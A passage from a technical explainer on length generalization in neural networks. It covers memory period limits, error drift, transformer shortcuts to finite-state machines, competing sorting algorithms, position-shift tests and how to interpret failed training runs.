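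The second column comes from their formula for reversing n bits with a memory whose labels repeat after L places, (L + (n − L)/2)/n. If L is 40 and n is 80, bits 1 and 41 share a label, as does each pair up to bits 40 and 80, and a lookup returns the later bit of the pair. The first 40 answers should be bits 80 down to 41, so all of them are right. The other 40 should be bits 40 down to 1, but the lookups return bits 80 down to 41 again, which match by chance half the time. The expected score is (40 + 20)/80, or 75%.

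Unlike the sudden fall, this fault leaves the first L answers intact however long the string is, so plotting errors by their position in the answer can identify it. Changing L is an even better test. He and Wu gave their three main reversal systems memories that repeated after 60, 210, 2,310 and 15,015 places, without retraining them. The first errors came at lengths 61, 212, 2,333 and 15,165, each the first length tested above the limit. Repeating position signals may cause the same kind of limit in a transformer. He and Wu cite one whose signals had periods of 5, 7, 11 and 13, and which copied strings of up to 5,005 symbols, the product of those periods.

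With either kind of slip, each additional bit multiplies the share of completely correct answers by 0.999, so the share is about 96% at length 40, 92% at 80, 85% at 160 and 61% at 500. Exact match is therefore the same for both kinds, but accuracy per bit differs. It stays at 99.9% if each slip makes only one bit wrong, and declines as answers get longer if a slip leaves the memory head one position off for the rest of the answer.

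Drift makes accuracy fall at an increasing rate as strings get longer. One of He and Wu's systems, which learned cycle navigation on short inputs, was right 95.6% of the time on strings of 41 to 90 symbols but only 50.1% of the time on strings of 441 to 490. If its chance of slipping at each step had been constant, its accuracy on the shorter strings would imply about 73% on the longer ones. The system must therefore have made errors more often as its runs went on. He and Wu attribute the loss to a graded quantity that the controller carries from step to step. Delétang and colleagues similarly suggest that small inaccuracies in the state or memory may add up, causing the slight decline in some of their successful networks. Rounding the stored values tests directly for drift, and it restored perfect scores in Robinson's adding network and Joulin and Mikolov's stack network.

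Some accuracy curves are flat but slightly below 100%. Two of He and Wu's systems, one for missing duplicate and one for binary addition, made about as many errors per symbol at length 500 as at training lengths. String length doesn't cause these errors, so the short examples are the place to look for them.

### Shortcuts through a state machine

A finite-state machine works through a string in order, since each state depends on the one before, but a transformer can reach the same answer in a different way. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) defines a shortcut as a way of reproducing all the machine's states with a number of layers that grows more slowly than the string's length. A shortcut in this sense is exact at the length it was built for, so it is not necessarily a flaw.

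One kind of shortcut treats each symbol as an instruction about the state and combines the instructions in pairs. For parity, 0 means "keep" and 1 means "switch". The string 10110100 takes three rounds:

| Round | Combined instructions |
|---|---|
| 1 | switch, keep, switch, keep |
| 2 | switch, switch |
| 3 | keep |

The parity starts as even and stays even, which is right for a string with four 1s. Eight symbols need three rounds and 1,024 symbols need ten. Liu and colleagues prove that this method works for every finite-state machine, because combining two instructions always gives another instruction from a finite list. But the number of rounds grows with the string's length, so a transformer with a fixed number of layers will have too few for long enough strings.

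Many machines have shortcuts that need only a fixed number of layers, however long the input is. Parity needs one layer, in which attention adds up the 1s and the rest of the layer determines whether the total is even. Tracking a token that moves left and right along a row with a wall at each end takes two. For some other machines, such as one that tracks five objects through arbitrary swaps, no transformer of practical size can work with a fixed number of layers unless the circuit class TC0 equals NC1, which appears to be larger. A model that fails on a task like this may therefore have too few layers, but a failure on parity needs another explanation.

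The parity shortcut fails because an ordinary layer has no built-in way to compute whether a total is even, so it has to learn the answer for each total separately. If a total of 83 never came up in training, nothing determines the layer's answer for it. Liu and colleagues note that a layer with a periodic function, such as a sine, wouldn't have this problem. In the even pairs task, by contrast, comparing the first and last symbols gives the right answer at every length, because the comparison has the same few possible outcomes no matter how long the string is.

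Liu and colleagues trained transformers with 1 to 16 layers on 19 state machines, using random strings of 100 symbols. The best of 20 runs scored above 99% on new strings for every machine, although results varied widely between runs. They then tested the parity models on strings of the same length with different proportions of 1s. Accuracy fell as the proportion moved away from the one half used in training, and the errors came on strings whose number of 1s had been rare in the training data. Only about one random 100-bit string in five million has fewer than 25 or more than 75 ones, so the training data probably contained none. An LSTM made no errors on the same strings.

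This test shows whether a failure comes from a shortcut or from unseen positions, since every position in the test strings was familiar. Liu and colleagues also shifted positions at random during training so that the network saw every position value it would need for longer strings. Accuracy on those strings improved but was still not perfect, and removing the positional encoding gave similar results, so unseen positions were only part of the cause.

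Transformers avoided this failure when they wrote each state in a scratchpad and their attention favoured recent symbols. They learned the step-by-step method and made no errors on longer strings or on strings with unusual proportions of 1s.

### Two ways to sort

A network can also learn either of two methods that work equally well on the training lengths. In *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes* (October 2026), Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues trained two-layer transformers to sort 16 different whole numbers. The networks had no positional encoding and one attention head per layer. In principle, this task needs only one layer.

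Gatmiry and colleagues compared trained networks that all sorted 16 numbers perfectly. When they removed the second attention layer from each one, accuracy stayed at 100% in some networks and fell to about zero in the others, with almost no results in between. They call the first kind single-stage and the second kind two-stage. The two-stage networks sorted much longer sequences almost perfectly, while the single-stage networks failed.

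The difference comes from the gaps between neighbouring numbers. When K different numbers come from the range 1 to N, the average gap after sorting is (N + 1)/(K + 1). With N = 256, that is about 15 for 16 numbers, 2 for 128 numbers and exactly 1 for all 256. A network that is bad at telling close numbers apart can therefore do well in training and fail on long sequences.

Single-stage networks have this weakness. Their one working attention layer spreads its weight over several candidates for the next number, 3.6 on average at the training length, and later parts of the network choose among them. In two-stage networks, the first layer mostly handles small gaps and the second handles large ones. For gaps in between, the first layer seems to supply an upper limit for the next number, which narrows the second layer's search. On typical gaps, the second layer picks the correct next number about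 99.5% of the time, and the first layer does so about 86% of the time.

This explanation can be tested without long inputs, because a short sequence of consecutive numbers also has gaps of 1. Single-stage networks trained on 32 numbers got 89% of the answers right on such sequences, while two-stage networks got all of them right. Random training data would almost never contain such a sequence.

Which method a network learns depends on its random starting weights, and small changes in their scale can decide it. In 100 runs where both layers' starting weights had the same scale, 26% of the networks became two-stage. Raising the second layer's scale from 0.01 to 0.013 increased this to 100%, while raising the first layer's to 0.012 instead reduced it to 0%. Gatmiry and colleagues suggest that the layer with larger weights develops first, so when that is the first layer, it can solve the task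 before the second begins to contribute.

The method a network learns also depends on the difficulty of the task and the size of the network. Nearly all networks became single-stage when there were 64 possible numbers, and most became two-stage when there were 512. Wider networks, which use more values to represent each number, were more likely to become single-stage. Networks seem to use the second layer when the task is hard for one layer of their width.

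Using more layers doesn't always help with long inputs. When the task was to find the smallest number, the single-stage networks generalised better because the two-stage ones struggled when many numbers were close to the minimum. At sorting, the single-stage networks failed with one attention head per layer but succeeded with two, even though they still didn't need the second layer. The failure is therefore specific to the single-stage method with one head, not to one-layer sorting in general.

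### Shifting the positions of a short string

He and Wu designed a test for whether a model's answers depend on a position or count that would take new values on longer inputs. The experimenter adds the same constant to every position or count and checks whether any answers change. If the answers depend only on matches between positions, they should stay the same, because equal numbers remain equal when the same constant is added to both. The test strings can be within the range of lengths used in training.

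They applied the test to the controllers that received the step number, using the constants 1, 10, 40 and 460. With the largest constant, a 40-symbol string gets the step numbers of a 500-symbol string. The table shows the largest share of answers that any of the four constants changed, with the range over three runs per task:

| Task | Answers changed | Accuracy at length 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Reversal and duplication | 0% | 100% |
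| Stack manipulation | at most 0.05% | 100% |
| Binary addition | 2.6% to 20.1% | 95.3% to 99.7% |
| Modular arithmetic without brackets | 33% to 55% | 29% to 67% |

He and Wu ran a second version in which the controllers could read their clocks. They shifted all the clocks together, along with the reading to which a clock resets. If they had not shifted the reset reading, a reset would have returned a clock to its old starting point and created mismatches unrelated to what the controller learned.

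The share of changed answers only roughly predicts how badly a model will do on long inputs. One addition run changed 20.1% of its answers and still scored 95.3% at length 500. In the second version, a modular arithmetic run changed only 1.6% and scored 78.9%. A run that passes can also fail later for other reasons, such as drift or a shortcut based on the string's contents.

Adding a constant to every position leaves all distances the same, so a transformer with distance-based encodings could pass the test and still fail at the first distance it has not seen. To test for that, the experimenter would have to spread out a short string's position numbers, for example by numbering its symbols 10, 20, 30, though this also changes which symbols count as neighbours.

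### What a failure allows one to conclude

A single failed run doesn't show that a kind of model can't learn a task. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* notes that success on longer inputs is often quite sensitive to the starting weights and the learning rate. In the sorting experiment with equal starting scales, 74% of networks learned the method that fails. Someone who trained only one network would probably have concluded that this kind of transformer can't learn to sort longer sequences. Even with five networks, there would have been a 22% chance that all of them failed.

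If many runs fail with different seeds and settings, the failures are evidence about the architecture, but only under that training protocol, which includes the training range, the format and the method of adjusting the weights. Delétang and colleagues say they could not find weights that solve the failed tasks with their protocol, but cannot guarantee that no such weights exist. They also can't rule out that a network could solve some task above its apparent level in the Chomsky hierarchy or fail at one below it. This caution was justified, because He and Wu later trained LSTMs that solved missing duplicate, a task that Delétang and colleagues' LSTMs had failed.

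Showing that an architecture cannot represent a task requires a proof, and the conclusion holds only under the proof's assumptions. For parity, Liu and colleagues prove that one transformer layer can compute it at all lengths up to any chosen maximum, if the layer is wide enough for that maximum. A wide enough transformer could therefore have computed parity across Delétang and colleagues' whole test range of up to 500 symbols, where their transformer scored 52%. That score is evidence about what training finds, but it doesn't show that transformers are unable to represent parity at those lengths.

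Zhou and colleagues, whose models had also failed at parity when they had to answer immediately, got transformers to generalise on it by changing the format. The new format adds index hints, so 00110 becomes a0b0c1d1e0. The model then copies the marker of each 1 and writes the parity so far after it, with + for even and − for odd. For this string, it writes

+ c − d +

and the last sign is the answer. Each new sign depends only on the previous one, and the markers make it easier to find the next 1. Most runs got 50-bit strings entirely right once the training strings were longer than about 35 bits. The earlier failure was therefore a failure to compute parity in one pass from unmarked bits, under the training methods that researchers had tried.

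A change of format can also cause a failure. In the same experiments, transformers finding the most frequent symbol in a string generalised well to longer strings when they answered directly. Their accuracy on those strings fell when Zhou and colleagues added a scratchpad that looks natural to a person but is harder for a transformer to compute than the answer itself.
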